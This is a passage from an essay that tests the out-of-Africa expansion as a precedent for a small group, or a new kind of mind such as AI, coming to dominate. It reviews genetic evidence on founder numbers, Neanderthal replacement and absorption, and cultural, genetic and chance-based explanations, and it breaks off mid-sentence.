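# The Out-of-Africa Expansion as a Precedent for a Small Group Becoming Dominant

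## The argument and the history behind it

In August 2024 Dwarkesh Patel published *How One Small Tribe Conquered the World 70,000 Years Ago*, an interview with the geneticist David Reich. Much of it concerns the out-of-Africa expansion, the spread of modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) from Africa and the Near East across Eurasia roughly 50,000 years ago. People of non-African descent trace most of their ancestry to the small population that expanded, and the other kinds of human then living in Eurasia no longer exist as separate groups. Patel, whose podcast has featured the heads of several AI companies, is interested in this history partly because of AI. If a small group once came to dominate the planet, a small group or a new kind of mind might do so again.

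In the episode's description Patel, not Reich, wrote that, 70,000 years ago, a "tribe of 1k-10k modern humans" had "killed off" every other kind of human. Reich is a professor of genetics and of human evolutionary biology at Harvard and runs a laboratory that has studied more than 50,000 ancient and modern genomes, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, in *David Reich on migration, mixed ancestries, and ancient DNA*. During the conversation, Patel brings up the figure of 1,000 to 10,000, which he remembers "from somewhere". Reich replies by explaining what a population bottleneck is and gives no number. Patel later qualified the claim as the guest in Greenberg's *Human evolution and AI evolution* (2024), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, where he described the account as an amateur's reading of the research and allowed that "it might not have been literally a tribe".

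The description also gives the wrong date for the event, because the other humans were still alive 70,000 years ago. According to Harvard's *Claims of pure bloodlines?*, Reich told a Harvard audience that at least five groups existed then, and that they differed from one another far more than any groups living today. The date instead fits the last common ancestral population of almost everyone in the world, which Reich placed at about 70,000 years ago in a second interview, Patel's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution* (2026). The exceptions he gave were the Khoisan of southern Africa and the rainforest hunter-gatherers of central Africa.

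### The people and the dates

"Archaic humans" are human groups that no longer exist in unmixed form. The best known are the Neanderthals, who lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 to about 40,000 years ago, according to *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026). Another group, the Denisovans, lived in Asia. Geneticists discovered them from DNA in a finger bone from a Siberian cave, and only recently matched a skull to them.

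In the standard model, the ancestors of modern humans first split from a population that later divided into Neanderthals and Denisovans. Reich told Patel in 2024 that this first split happened 500,000 to 750,000 years ago. *Estimating divergence times from DNA sequences* (2021) gives a range of 510,000 to 707,000 years. In the preprint *Hypothesis*, Reich (2026) uses an older range of 694,000 to 825,000 years and dates the later division between Neanderthals and Denisovans to 504,000 to 585,000 years ago. All these dates depend on an assumed mutation rate and a simplified picture of how the populations behaved, so they can't support an estimate much more precise than "somewhere between 500,000 and 800,000 years ago".

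The expansion itself is much better dated. Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024) report in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* that modern humans reached Europe more than 45,000 years ago and overlapped there with Neanderthals for at least 5,000 years. They found that every non-African whose genome has been sequenced, living or ancient, carries Neanderthal DNA from one shared episode of interbreeding 45,000 to 49,000 years ago, so their ancestors must still have been a single population at that time. Modern humans had left Africa earlier, but on this reasoning, modern human remains from outside Africa that are older than about 50,000 years belong to other populations. Denisovans were also still alive then, because everyone with Denisovan ancestry carries the shared Neanderthal DNA too, so the mixing with Denisovans came later.

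Reich now doubts the older part of this chronology. Across most of the genome, Neanderthals resemble Denisovans more than they resemble modern humans, but their mitochondrial DNA, inherited from the mother, and their Y chromosome, inherited from the father, are closer to ours. The usual explanation is that the modern human lineage contributed about 5 percent of Neanderthal ancestry 200,000 to 300,000 years ago. But the chance that both then spread through the whole Neanderthal population by luck is 5 percent of 5 percent, or one in 400. In the preprint, Reich proposes instead that a population with a new stone-working technique, called Levallois, expanded out of one region 250,000 to 400,000 years ago. In Europe it interbred with the locals until its descendants, the Neanderthals, had about 95 percent archaic ancestry. Reich told Patel that the idea is "probably wrong" but much more plausible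 than the accepted model.

Modern humans have a mixed origin too. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, infer that the ancestors of everyone alive came from two populations that diverged about 1.5 million years ago and mixed about 300,000 years ago, in a ratio of roughly 80 to 20. This does not change the dates of the later expansion, but it makes the distinction between "modern" and "archaic" less clear, which matters for any argument that treats the arrival of modern humans as the arrival of a new kind of mind.

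### Reading ancestry and population size from DNA

Most of these claims depend on ancient DNA, which laboratories recover from old bones, teeth or sediments and then sequence. Contamination is a constant problem. In the Neanderthal samples that Bossoms Mesa and colleagues processed, present-day human DNA made up between 0.4 and 90 percent of the material. Old DNA decays in a characteristic way, so the team kept only the fragments that showed this chemical damage.

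One well-preserved genome carries information about many people, because a person inherits DNA from two parents, four grandparents and, far enough back, tens of thousands of ancestors. Geneticists establish ancestry by counting how often genomes share the same variants. These counts also reveal admixture, meaning interbreeding between populations that had been separate. A Neanderthal genome matches European and East Asian genomes more often than African ones. It would match them all equally often if Neanderthals had never mixed with modern humans after the two populations split. Reich, who worked on the first Neanderthal genome and had expected no interbreeding, spent several years trying to explain this result away. Neanderthals account for 2 to 3 percent of the ancestry of non-Africans today.

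Geneticists can date the mixing from the length of the Neanderthal stretches in people's DNA. A child of a Neanderthal and a modern human receives one full set of Neanderthal chromosomes. In every later generation the chromosomes exchange pieces, and the Neanderthal stretches get shorter. Sümer and colleagues measured these stretches in people who died about 45,000 years ago at Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in Czechia, and estimated that the mixing happened 56 to 98 generations before they lived. At 29 years per generation, that is roughly 1,600 to 2,800 years. Adding this to the radiocarbon date of one of the Ranis individuals gives the range of 45,000 to 49,000 years ago.

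Population size is harder, and the argument about a "small tribe" depends on it. Geneticists do not estimate a headcount. They estimate the effective population size, which is the number of breeding individuals in an idealised population, mating at random and constant in size, that would show the same genetic diversity as the real one. It usually falls well below the number of people alive. Lewin and Eyre‐Walker (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes*, use the standard relation for organisms that carry two copies of each chromosome:

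diversity ≈ 4 × effective population size × mutation rate

Diversity here means the share of sites at which two copies of the same stretch of DNA differ. An idealised population of N individuals holds 2N copies of each stretch, and two copies picked at random trace back to a common ancestral copy 2N generations ago on average. Mutations have accumulated down both lines of descent since then, for an average total of 4N generations, which explains the factor of four.

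In the two early modern humans with high-quality genomes, one from Ranis and the other from Zlatý kůň, Sümer and colleagues found 7 to 8 differing sites per 10,000. In Neanderthals the figure is about 2. Take a mutation rate of 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ per site per generation:

- early modern humans: 0.00075 ÷ (4 × 1.25 × 10⁻⁸) = 15,000
- Neanderthals: 0.0002 ÷ (4 × 1.25 × 10⁻⁸) = 4,000

The newest high-quality Neanderthal genome, from Goyet in Belgium, has only 1.51 differing sites per 10,000, which implies an effective population size of about 3,000. These estimates depend on the mutation rate, which is uncertain. *A phylogenetic estimate of canine retrotransposition rates based on genome assembly comparisons* (2025), a paper on dogs that reviews the human figures, reports that recent estimates for humans cluster between 1.1 and 1.45 × 10⁻⁸. Over that range, the estimate for modern humans falls from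 about 17,000 to 13,000. The Neanderthal population is smaller at any of these rates, which fits poorly with the account of a tiny group overcoming everyone else.

The figure of 15,000 is a long-term effective size, so it doesn't tell us how many people left Africa. Effective size follows headcount only loosely. Across 50 species, Lewin and Eyre‐Walker found that a tenfold larger headcount goes with an effective size only 1.23 times larger. The formula also averages over the whole age of the genetic variation, which in humans is hundreds of thousands of years, so a brief bottleneck barely changes the result. A population of 1,000 breeding individuals loses one part in 2,000 of its diversity per generation, so fifty generations at that size, some 1,450 years, would remove only about 2.5 percent. The diversity of the Ranis people, for example, gives the long-term figure of 15,000, yet Sümer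 and colleagues inferred a population of around 300 over the last fifty generations or so. They based this on long stretches where a person's two chromosome copies are identical, a sign of shared recent ancestors.

The "tribe" claim depends on evidence of a founder event, or bottleneck, in which relatively few people become the ancestors of a large later population. Geneticists look for one with methods that estimate population size through time. The most common, the pairwise sequentially Markovian coalescent (PSMC), works from a single genome. At each place in the genome, a person's two copies descend from a common ancestor, which is recent if the copies hardly differ and remote if they differ a lot. If an unusually large share of these common ancestors falls in one period, the population was small then, because two lines of descent traced back through a small population soon reach a shared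 ancestor. *Indigenous Arabs are descendants of the earliest split from ancient Eurasian populations* (2016) used this method and found that the population ancestral to non-Africans was small between 100,000 and 30,000 years ago, and smallest around 60,000 years ago. Reich, too, told Patel that the founder event came well before the mixing with Neanderthals, perhaps by tens of thousands of years, and that nobody knows where it took place. Arabia and the Nile Valley are both possible. The number of founders is a separate and more contested question.

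### Four premises

Patel tells the history as a story, with a moral about what happens when one group "figures something out". As an argument it has four premises:

1. The founders were few.
2. Their descendants took the place of all other humans.
3. An advantage that the others lacked explains this outcome.
4. Something similar could happen today.

The second premise is ambiguous. In a replacement, one population dies out and another takes over its territory, with little ancestry carried over. In an absorption, a population ceases to be distinct because its members merge into another by interbreeding. "Killed off" implies a violent replacement. The two can be hard to tell apart, as a computer simulation in Reich's preprint illustrates. Reich divided an imaginary Europe into a grid of 400 cells, filled it with archaic humans, and let modern humans enter at one corner. Each cell could support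 20 archaic or 40 modern people. Children belonged to their father's group, and a little interbreeding took place wherever the groups met. The last archaic male line always disappeared eventually. But the few pioneers at the front kept taking in local DNA and then multiplying, so by the far side of the grid typically only a small fraction of the original newcomers' genes remained. The male lines therefore show a complete replacement, even though the rest of the genome shows that the locals absorbed the newcomers. In the expansion of 50,000 years ago the proportions were reversed, with only 2 to 3 percent of ancestry coming from Neanderthals.

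Premise 4 has two readings, and Patel's remarks contain both. In the first, a small group of people gains power over everyone else, perhaps because it controls a technology that others lack. Patel's other examples in the conversation with Greenberg fit this reading: the farmers who spread from the Near East into Europe, and the Yamnaya, herders from the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas who expanded about 5,000 years ago. Both groups were modern humans who displaced other modern humans. In the second reading, a new kind of mind displaces an older one, with AI in the position of the modern humans and present-day people in that of the Neanderthals. Patel used this reading in 2024 when he put to Reich the argument that bigger brains let humans dominate the earth and that bigger AI models may be similarly powerful. Reich doubted that the analogy applies in any simple way.

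The two readings depend on different premises. A small group of people seizing power resembles the expansion only if the founders really were few, whereas a new kind of mind could displace an old one however many copies of it existed at the start. The readings also depend on what gave the founders their advantage. If they had the same mental abilities as their rivals and merely better tools or organisation, the history is a precedent for one group of people overtaking another, and is much less relevant to what happens when one kind of mind meets a more capable one. If the difference lay in the brain, the reading about a new kind of mind is stronger.

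## The founders' numbers and the fate of the other humans

### The number of founders

Patel's range of 1,000 to 10,000 is close to published genetic estimates if it refers to effective population size rather than a headcount. *The great human expansion* (Henn, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman 2019), a review first published in 2012, reports estimates of 12,800 to 14,400 for the ancestral African population, followed by a five- to tenfold reduction that began 50,000 to 65,000 years ago. According to the review, researchers generally assume that one or more groups with an effective size of about 1,000 to 2,500 moved from Africa into the Near East. It also cites an estimate as low as 450.

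A widely used model, which Gravel and colleagues fitted in 2011, puts the population at a more exact-looking 1,861 and keeps it at that size for 1,120 generations. At 25 to 29 years per generation, that is about 30,000 years, so the model can't be describing a single crossing by one band. *Predicting Carriers of Ongoing Selective Sweeps without Knowledge of the Favored Allele* (2015) explains that the small phase in Gravel's model runs from the split between Africans and non-Africans to the split between Europeans and Asians, with some migration between the populations during that time. *A Temporal Perspective on the Interplay of Demography and Selection* (2017) uses a closely related model, in which the ancestors of Europeans shrink to 13 percent of their former number 2,000 generations ago and stay small until a further reduction 920 generations ago.

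The estimate of 1,861 founders is uncertain. In the model, Europeans and Asians separate 920 generations ago, or roughly 25,000 years. But a man who lived at Tianyuan in China about 40,000 years ago was already more closely related to many present-day Asians than to Europeans. The mutation rate probably explains the discrepancy. Geneticists then commonly assumed about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ mutations per site per generation, twice the rate they use now, and halving the rate roughly doubles every population size and every date. This simple rescaling gives the founders an effective size of about 3,500 and means they stayed small for some 2,100 generations.

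Size and duration are also hard to separate. A population of 1,861 breeding individuals loses one part in 3,722 of its diversity per generation, so after 1,120 generations it retains

(1 − 1/3,722)^1,120 ≈ 0.74

of what it had. A population of 166 that stayed small for only 100 generations would retain the same share. The balance of rare and common variants helps to tell such histories apart, but only partly, so a founder size quoted without a duration is half an estimate. Later work has done more to confirm the timing than to settle the number. *The genomic history of the Middle East* (2021), for example, finds a marked drop in the ancestors of all Middle Easterners 50,000 to 70,000 years ago.

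Henn and colleagues describe a series of foundings in which each new colony split off from the last and took only a sample of its genetic diversity. Diversity in present-day populations therefore falls steadily with distance from Africa.

Reich told Patel that the founders were not unusually few for their time. His laboratory has sequenced DNA from African hunter-gatherers who lived up to 15,000 years ago, and group after group appears to have numbered some hundreds and rarely exchanged people with its neighbours. Such groups lost diversity over time but occasionally merged and regained it, which is why Africa as a whole remained so diverse. On this account, the founders differed in that they spread so successfully that they hardly mixed with others and never regained the diversity they had lost.

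This is plausible, though it assumes that conditions of the last 15,000 years also held in a period from which nobody has recovered African DNA. Genomes of living people partly support it. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* (2014) finds that effective population size declined between about 120,000 and 30,000 years ago in every population it examines. It fell to 8 or 9 percent of its peak in the ancestors of Asians and Europeans, to 31 percent in those of the Yoruba of West Africa, and to 74 percent in those of the Khoisan.

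The founders were few, but even the lower estimates of their effective size imply several bands. Reich puts a band at hundreds of people, sometimes a thousand, and a population's headcount usually exceeds its effective size. The founders' Neanderthal rivals were also few, with a long-term effective size of only 3,000 to 4,000.

### Groups that left no descendants

Other small groups of modern humans spread across Eurasia at about the same time, but most of those known from DNA left no known living descendants. The people of Ranis and Zlatý kůň, who lived about 45,000 years ago, are the best documented. Sümer and colleagues obtained DNA from six individuals at Ranis, including a mother and her young daughter, and compared it with the genome of a woman from Zlatý kůň, 230 kilometres away. The woman was a fifth- or sixth-degree relative of two of them, about as close as a second cousin.

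Finding such relatives among so few remains suggests a tiny population. In addition to the estimate of about 300, the team made a second one from long stretches of DNA that two people share, which are more common when there are fewer possible shared ancestors. For the best-preserved Ranis man and the Zlatý kůň woman, this gave an effective size of about 160. The ranges of the two estimates, 242 to 374 and 100 to 240, do not overlap, but the larger estimate reflects roughly the last fifty generations and the smaller one the last fifteen, so the group may have been shrinking. The Ranis man had also inherited the same variant from both parents at three of five immune-system genes, a pattern the team otherwise found only in isolated present-day populations.

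These people belonged to the earliest known branch of the population that left Africa. Although they carried the same Neanderthal DNA as all other non-Africans, they have no known descendants. Another team had reported a trace of their ancestry in two people who lived in Crimea 36,000 to 37,000 years ago, but Sümer and colleagues could not reproduce that result with their better genomes.

Prüfer, Posth and colleagues (2021), in *A genome sequence from a modern human skull over 45,000 years old*, had already found no continuity between the Zlatý kůň woman and people who lived after about 40,000 years ago. The same holds, or nearly holds, for most other modern humans of that age with usable DNA:

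| People | Place | Age in years | Generations since last known Neanderthal mixing | Contribution to later populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranis and Zlatý kůň | Germany and Czechia | about 45,000 | 56 to 98 | none found |
| Ust'-Ishim | Siberia | about 44,000 | 30 to 50 | none found |
| Bacho Kiro | Bulgaria | about 44,000 | under 20 | little or none |
| Oase 1 | Romania | about 40,000 | under 6 | none found |
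| Tianyuan | China | about 40,000 | only the shared episode | part of the population ancestral to East Asians |

Oase 1 had so recent a Neanderthal ancestor that 6 to 9 percent of his genome was Neanderthal.

Reich compares the expansion to a forest fire in the Near East that threw sparks into Europe, Siberia and South Asia. These early groups mixed with the local Neanderthals, then died out along with them. He says most later Eurasian ancestry comes from another wave that left the Near East after 39,000 years ago. That date fits Europe better than East Asia, where relatives of the Tianyuan man left descendants. Prüfer and colleagues suggest that the population break in Europe may be linked to a huge volcanic eruption in Italy about 39,000 years ago, which disrupted the climate and could have hurt both Neanderthals and modern humans.

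The vanished groups were modern humans from the same source as the founders, and they presumably had most of the same advantages. Yet of the five populations in the table, four left few descendants or none. Five is a small sample, but it suggests that small groups that set out across Eurasia usually went extinct. The founders look destined to succeed only because everyone now alive outside Africa descends from them.

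### Replacement or absorption

Reich told Patel that 10 to 20 percent of the ancestors of non-Africans living around 70,000 years ago were Neanderthals. Neanderthal DNA makes up only about 2 percent of non-African genomes today, a number Reich thinks is misleading because it suggests that modern humans replaced Neanderthals with little mixing. On average, the two figures should agree. If one in ten people in a mixed population is a Neanderthal, and everyone has equally many descendants, Neanderthal DNA should stay at about 10 percent.

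Reich attributes the loss of Neanderthal DNA to natural selection. Chance outweighs selection unless a harmful mutation reduces its carriers' number of children by more than roughly one part in twice the effective population size. That threshold is one in 6,000 for Neanderthals, whose effective size was 3,000, and one in 30,000 for modern humans, whose effective size was 15,000. A mutation that reduced the number of children by one in 10,000 could therefore spread by chance among Neanderthals, while selection would tend to remove it among modern humans. Over half a million years, Reich says, Neanderthals accumulated thousands of slightly harmful mutations. Someone who inherited 2,000 mutations, each with that effect, would have nearly 20 percent fewer children. In the mixed population, people with less Neanderthal DNA left more descendants, generation after generation, so most of the Neanderthals'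 DNA disappeared even though they remained among the population's ancestors.

The founders' own bottleneck was too mild to do similar damage. In *Constraining models of dominance for nonsynonymous mutations in the human genome*, Kyriazis and Lohmueller (2024) simulated its effect on the burden of harmful mutations. In the simulations, the burden in non-Africans ranged from 1.5 percent lower to 1.9 percent higher than in Africans, depending on how much a healthy copy of a gene masks a harmful one.

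The early genomes allow a check on the timing. Some eighty generations after the mixing, the people of Ranis and Zlatý kůň already had only about 2.9 percent Neanderthal DNA. If the share began at 10 to 20 percent, it must have shrunk by an average of 1.5 to 2.4 percent of its remaining size per generation, and probably much faster at first, when the harmful mutations were still close together on long stretches of DNA. Selection was that strong in parts of the genome. People today have five large regions without any Neanderthal DNA, and the Ranis individuals had none there either, though the Zlatý kůň woman still carried a Neanderthal stretch in one of them.

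None of this establishes the starting share of Neanderthal DNA, because selection would also have cleared those regions if the share had been 5 percent. Reich attributes the range of 10 to 20 percent to a series of papers he does not name. The evidence for selection is stronger than the evidence for that range. Henn and colleagues point out that archaic admixture of 10 percent or more would disturb the smooth decline of genetic diversity with distance from Africa. But that objection applies to Neanderthal DNA that survived, and hardly to DNA that selection removed within eighty generations.

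Reich also suggests a more radical version, in which non-Africans are Neanderthals whom waves of incoming modern humans gradually transformed. He compares this to African savanna elephants, which carry the mitochondrial DNA of forest elephants. Mitochondrial DNA passes from mother to daughter, and apparently savanna bulls kept breeding into forest herds until it was all that remained of the original population. However, no living person is known to have Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA or a Neanderthal Y chromosome. A minority of 10 or 20 percent could easily lose both by chance, but if Neanderthals had been the main population, one would expect some trace of their maternal or paternal lines.

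If late Neanderthals were merging with modern humans, some of them should have had modern human grandparents or great-grandparents. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues collected genetic data from 27 Neanderthals from Belgium and France, most of whom lived between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, and had enough DNA to look for recent modern human ancestry in ten. They expected any mixing since modern humans arrived to have left several stretches of modern human DNA longer than one centimorgan, a unit of distance along a chromosome. The longest candidate measured 0.41 centimorgans, which fits much older contact. Including earlier studies, 16 Neanderthals less than 50,000 years old now have genome-wide data, and none shows recent modern human ancestry. By contrast, all 13 modern humans from Eurasia with genomes older than 40,000 years have Neanderthal ancestry, four of them from only 4 to 10 generations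 back.

This counts against absorption, but less than it first appears to. Even in a random sample of 16, finding none would be compatible with about one late Neanderthal in six having had a recent modern human ancestor. The sample is also far from random, since many of these Neanderthals come from a single river basin. Dates for bone tools suggest that modern humans may not have reached Belgium until the Neanderthals had gone, in which case the two groups could not have mixed there. The Neanderthal DNA in people today is slightly closer to that of a Neanderthal from Vindija in Croatia than to the Belgian genome, so most of the mixing probably happened outside Belgium. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues add that the children of mixed couples may mostly have grown up among modern humans. Absorption of that kind would leave no trace in Neanderthal genomes.

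Before they dispersed, the founders' descendants most likely absorbed some Neanderthals, perhaps a substantial number, and they later replaced the Neanderthals across most of Europe. Nearly all the Neanderthal DNA in living people comes from the early absorption. The Oase and Bacho Kiro genomes show that modern humans and Neanderthals also had children together in Europe, but those mixed groups left few or no descendants. Premise 2 therefore largely holds for the Neanderthals of Europe. The Denisovans also passed on some DNA through later mixing in Asia, but their end is much less well documented. Patel's "killed off" goes further than this evidence, because the same DNA would result whether the last Neanderthals died by violence, hunger or disease.

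### An earlier replacement among the Neanderthals

The Neanderthals whom modern humans met in Europe had only recently spread across it. Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, added ten new mitochondrial genomes to 49 published ones. Of the 22 from late Neanderthals, 20 belong to a single maternal lineage that ranged from Spain to the Caucasus and began to diversify about 65,000 years ago. Earlier European Neanderthals had belonged to several other lineages. The archaeological record shows a matching pattern. Sites become scarcer after 80,000 years ago, are densest in southern France during a severe cold phase between 70,000 and 60,000 years ago, and then spread out again. Fotiadou and colleagues infer that one group survived the cold in southwestern France and repopulated the continent.

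The turnover was not complete, however. The two exceptions in their sample both come from France, and Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found a third at Couvin in Belgium. They also found that the Y chromosomes of two late Belgian Neanderthals most resemble those from Chagyrskaya Cave in Siberia. These branches separated about 118,000 years ago, so some older paternal lines evidently survived the turnover.

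The maternal lineages also point to a steep fall in the effective size of the Neanderthal population from about 44,500 years ago, reaching a low around 42,000 years ago. The Belgian and French genomes, however, show no loss of diversity over time. *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) quotes Benjamin Peter, a co-author of the genome study, as saying that this population "does not seem to be dying out". Despite the apparent conflict, the two findings can both be right. The high-quality Belgian genome comes from someone who lived about 45,000 years ago, before the fall began, and even a severe decline takes many generations to show up in overall diversity.

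If Fotiadou and colleagues are right about the refuge in France, a small population of Neanderthals replaced other Neanderthals across most of Europe some 15,000 years before modern humans arrived. An expansion from few founders is therefore not by itself evidence of a new kind of mind.

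## Why modern humans outlasted the others

Reich told Patel in 2024 that he was "very sympathetic to the idea that it's hardly genetic". He thought modern humans had probably developed some cultural innovation, such as a new way of storing or sharing information, but he said the question was outside his expertise. According to *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018), the prevailing view among archaeologists is that modern humans had a more advanced culture than Neanderthals, perhaps because of better cognitive abilities. Other specialists see no substantial difference in technology or cognition and think modern humans simply outnumbered the Neanderthals.

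### Culture and critical mass

A cultural explanation has to account for a long delay. People with skeletons like ours appeared 200,000 to 300,000 years ago. But Reich told Patel in 2026 that for most of the time since then, they made the same kind of stone tools as Neanderthals and were not obviously more impressive.

In 2024 he had outlined a mechanism that could produce such a delay. A band of several hundred people builds up knowledge of tools and ways to survive. Now and then a disaster kills the few elders who know a technique, and an isolated band has nobody to relearn it from. In a larger population, or one in regular contact with its neighbours, somebody else usually still knows the technique, so the population learns more than it forgets. The extra knowledge lets it feed more people, who can invent and remember more, and beyond a critical mass the growth sustains itself. On this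 account, the world of 50,000 years ago contained thousands of small groups whose members all had the necessary abilities, and the process happened to take off in one of them.

Reich's example of a loss is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. He told Patel that the Tasmanians had fire and then forgot it. That is wrong as stated, because European visitors described their campfires and the burning sticks they carried from camp to camp. The dispute is over whether they could light a new fire or had to keep old ones going. The claim that they couldn't light one depends largely on colonial observers who never saw them do it, and other colonial accounts do mention fire-lighting. The evidence is better for the loss of bone tools and fishing, which disappear from the Tasmanian archaeological record between about 4,000 and 3,000 years ago, though people may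 have given them up because they were no longer worth the effort.

Wakano and colleagues put the idea of a critical mass into mathematical form. In their model, each newborn picks a random member of the group and learns a useful skill if that person has it. Skilled people lose the skill at a rate γ and unskilled people invent it at a rate δ, so the skilled share of the group settles at

θ = δ ÷ (γ + δ)

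The land supports a larger population once the number of skilled people reaches a threshold. Suppose that a fifth of people are skilled, and that the land supports 1,000 people when fewer than 300 are skilled and 3,000 otherwise. A group of 1,000 then has 200 skilled members and stays small, while a group of 3,000 has 600 and stays large. Two groups with identical abilities can therefore differ threefold in size just because one of them once crossed the threshold.

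Whether Neanderthals could survive alongside a larger group of modern humans depends on how much the two groups needed the same resources. Suppose an area could support 1,000 Neanderthals on their own, but 3,000 modern humans also live there. If each modern human uses a fraction *b* of the resources a Neanderthal needs, the area can support only 1,000 − 3,000*b* Neanderthals, and it can support none once *b* reaches one third.

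This work extends a model that Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki published in 2016. They assumed that larger populations innovate more and that a higher level of culture lets the land support more people. Under these assumptions, a small population can displace a larger one with a lower level of culture, even if the two are equally intelligent. This is more likely when populations grow faster than culture changes, presumably because the larger group then has no time to catch up. The small group's cultural lead is a starting condition of the model, so the model can't show that modern humans had one.

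Among recent hunter-gatherers, the number of tool types does not rise with population, which is evidence against a link between population size and culture. Wakano and colleagues answer that these peoples may all be close to the same one of the two stable states, in which case the link would not show up. This defence is reasonable, but it also means that data on recent hunter-gatherers can hardly test the theory.

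The timing is a more serious problem for the cultural explanation. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, point out that before the replacement, modern humans and Neanderthals in the Levant left indistinguishable tools. Art and more complex tools became common in Europe only during the replacement and in the ten millennia after it. In Siberia, East Asia and the Australian region, the full set appeared another 10,000 to 20,000 years later. Kolodny and Feldman suggest that the cultural flowering was a result of the expansion and of contact between the two groups, not their cause. Culture could still be the explanation, since better cooperation or wider social networks might leave little trace in stone, but most of the finds usually cited as evidence for it are too late.

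### Brains, genes and the voice

Reich told Patel that the ancestors modern humans shared with Neanderthals probably already had brains as large as ours, so brain size can't be what set modern humans apart.

A single late mutation is unlikely too. If one had made people more capable 50,000 to 100,000 years ago and then spread to everyone, all living humans would share a recent ancestor at that place in the genome. Reich told Patel that geneticists find no place where everyone's common ancestor is as recent as 100,000 or even 150,000 years ago, although they find many where it dates to 400,000 to 500,000 years ago. A mutation of this kind did not spread through non-Africans alone either, since there are almost no variants that all Europeans have and all West Africans lack. This leaves older genetic changes, or many small ones that each became only slightly more common.

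Speech is the best candidate for an older change. Cells attach chemical tags called methyl groups to DNA, which usually reduce a gene's activity. Tagged and untagged DNA decay differently after death, so geneticists can infer where the tags were in an ancient genome. *Differential DNA methylation of vocal and facial anatomy genes in modern humans* (Gokhman, Nissim-Rafinia and colleagues, 2020) compared 63 maps of these tags from modern and archaic humans, and used six from chimpanzees to determine in which lineage each change had occurred. It counted only regions where all the samples from one group fell outside the range of the others. It found 873 regions, linked to 588 genes, that had changed in the modern human lineage. Genes that affect the vocal folds were about twice as common among these 588 as chance would predict, and genes that affect the larynx were 1.7 times as common. The Neanderthal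 and Denisovan lineages showed no such excess.

Reich, a co-author, finds the result persuasive and very strange. But the archaic samples come from only two Neanderthals and one Denisovan, and all the samples are from bones and teeth, so nobody has measured the larynx itself. Gokhman and colleagues infer what the genes do from patients with defective versions of them, whose symptoms range from slight hoarseness to complete loss of speech. These cases don't show how a milder change would affect a healthy voice, or whether it would help anyone talk. Several of the genes that changed most also shape the face, which protrudes less in modern humans, so a different voice may have been a side effect of changes to the face.

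The changes may also be too old to explain by themselves an expansion that happened 50,000 years ago. Patel objected that all living humans have this vocal tract, including the Khoisan, whose ancestors had largely separated from everyone else's by about 200,000 years ago. Reich replied that low-level interbreeding continued until about 100,000 years ago, so the change could have spread later. But his own remark about the lack of recent common ancestors makes a late spread less likely. Better speech may well have been necessary for the critical-mass process, but something else must have started it.

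### Small numbers and chance

The Neanderthals might have died out even if they had equalled modern humans in every cognitive, social and cultural trait. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) conclude from models that three dangers to small populations might have been enough: inbreeding, bad luck in births and deaths, and Allee effects, which are the difficulties animals have finding mates or cooperating when there are few of them. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* describes skeletal evidence of inbreeding in a Neanderthal family from northern Spain.

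However, Neanderthals had survived in small numbers for hundreds of thousands of years. Wakano and colleagues note that they seem to have recovered each time the climate improved, and that their numbers in Germany may have peaked just before modern humans arrived. It would be a remarkable coincidence if chance alone had wiped them out within a few thousand years of that arrival. According to Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*, climate scientists who simulated the period found that only competition with modern humans could explain such a rapid disappearance.

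Kolodny and Feldman avoid the coincidence by making the newcomers' arrival the cause, but they still give the newcomers no advantage. In their model, Europe and the Levant have room for a fixed number of bands. At each step a randomly chosen band dies out, and a copy of another band takes over its territory. Occasionally a band from Africa gets the territory instead.

In Kolodny and Feldman's model, with 100 territories, a newly arrived band has about a 1 in 100 chance of settling. If it settles, there is about a 1 in 100 chance that its descendants eventually hold every territory, so only about one arrival in 10,000 leads to a complete takeover. But modern humans could keep arriving after each failure, while the Neanderthals had no reserve population elsewhere, so their extinction was certain as long as migration out of Africa continued. Kolodny and Feldman also let migration run both ways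 at equal rates. The odds then favoured the larger population by roughly the square of the size ratio, so if Africa had twice as many bands as Europe, modern humans would win about four times in five.

The smaller group wins in the 2016 model because it has better techniques, whereas modern humans win in this one because more of them keep arriving. Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, object that this is still an advantage. If modern humans could move into Neanderthal territory but Neanderthals could not move into theirs, something must have caused the difference. The same objection applies to *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, in which small groups from a modern human population, treated as infinite, repeatedly join the Neanderthals.

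Shultz and colleagues also argue that chance is too slow. They simulated a line of 100 bands, half Neanderthal and half modern human, which competed only at the border. When each side won half the contests, it took about 250,000 cycles for one side to disappear. When modern humans won 55 percent, the Neanderthals disappeared after about 50,000 cycles. For the evenly matched simulation to fit into 10,000 years, the average band would have to last only four years. If bands lasted 20 years, it would take 50,000 years.

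This argument depends on the length of the line, because the time that replacement by chance takes grows with the square of the length. Kolodny and Feldman also ran a version with bands in lines, but they divided Europe into ten parallel lines, a number they admit is somewhat arbitrary. With ten bands in a line, each territory typically changed hands 28 times before the Neanderthals were gone, compared with 694 times with fifty bands. Over the roughly 5,000 years that the two groups overlapped in Europe, that is once every 180 years or once every seven. Only the slower rate seems plausible, but nobody knows which layout is closer to the truth, so the speed of the replacement can't rule out chance.

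If there was an advantage, it may have been tiny. A population of 2,000 that grows by 1 percent per generation for 10,000 years, or 345 generations of 29 years, reaches

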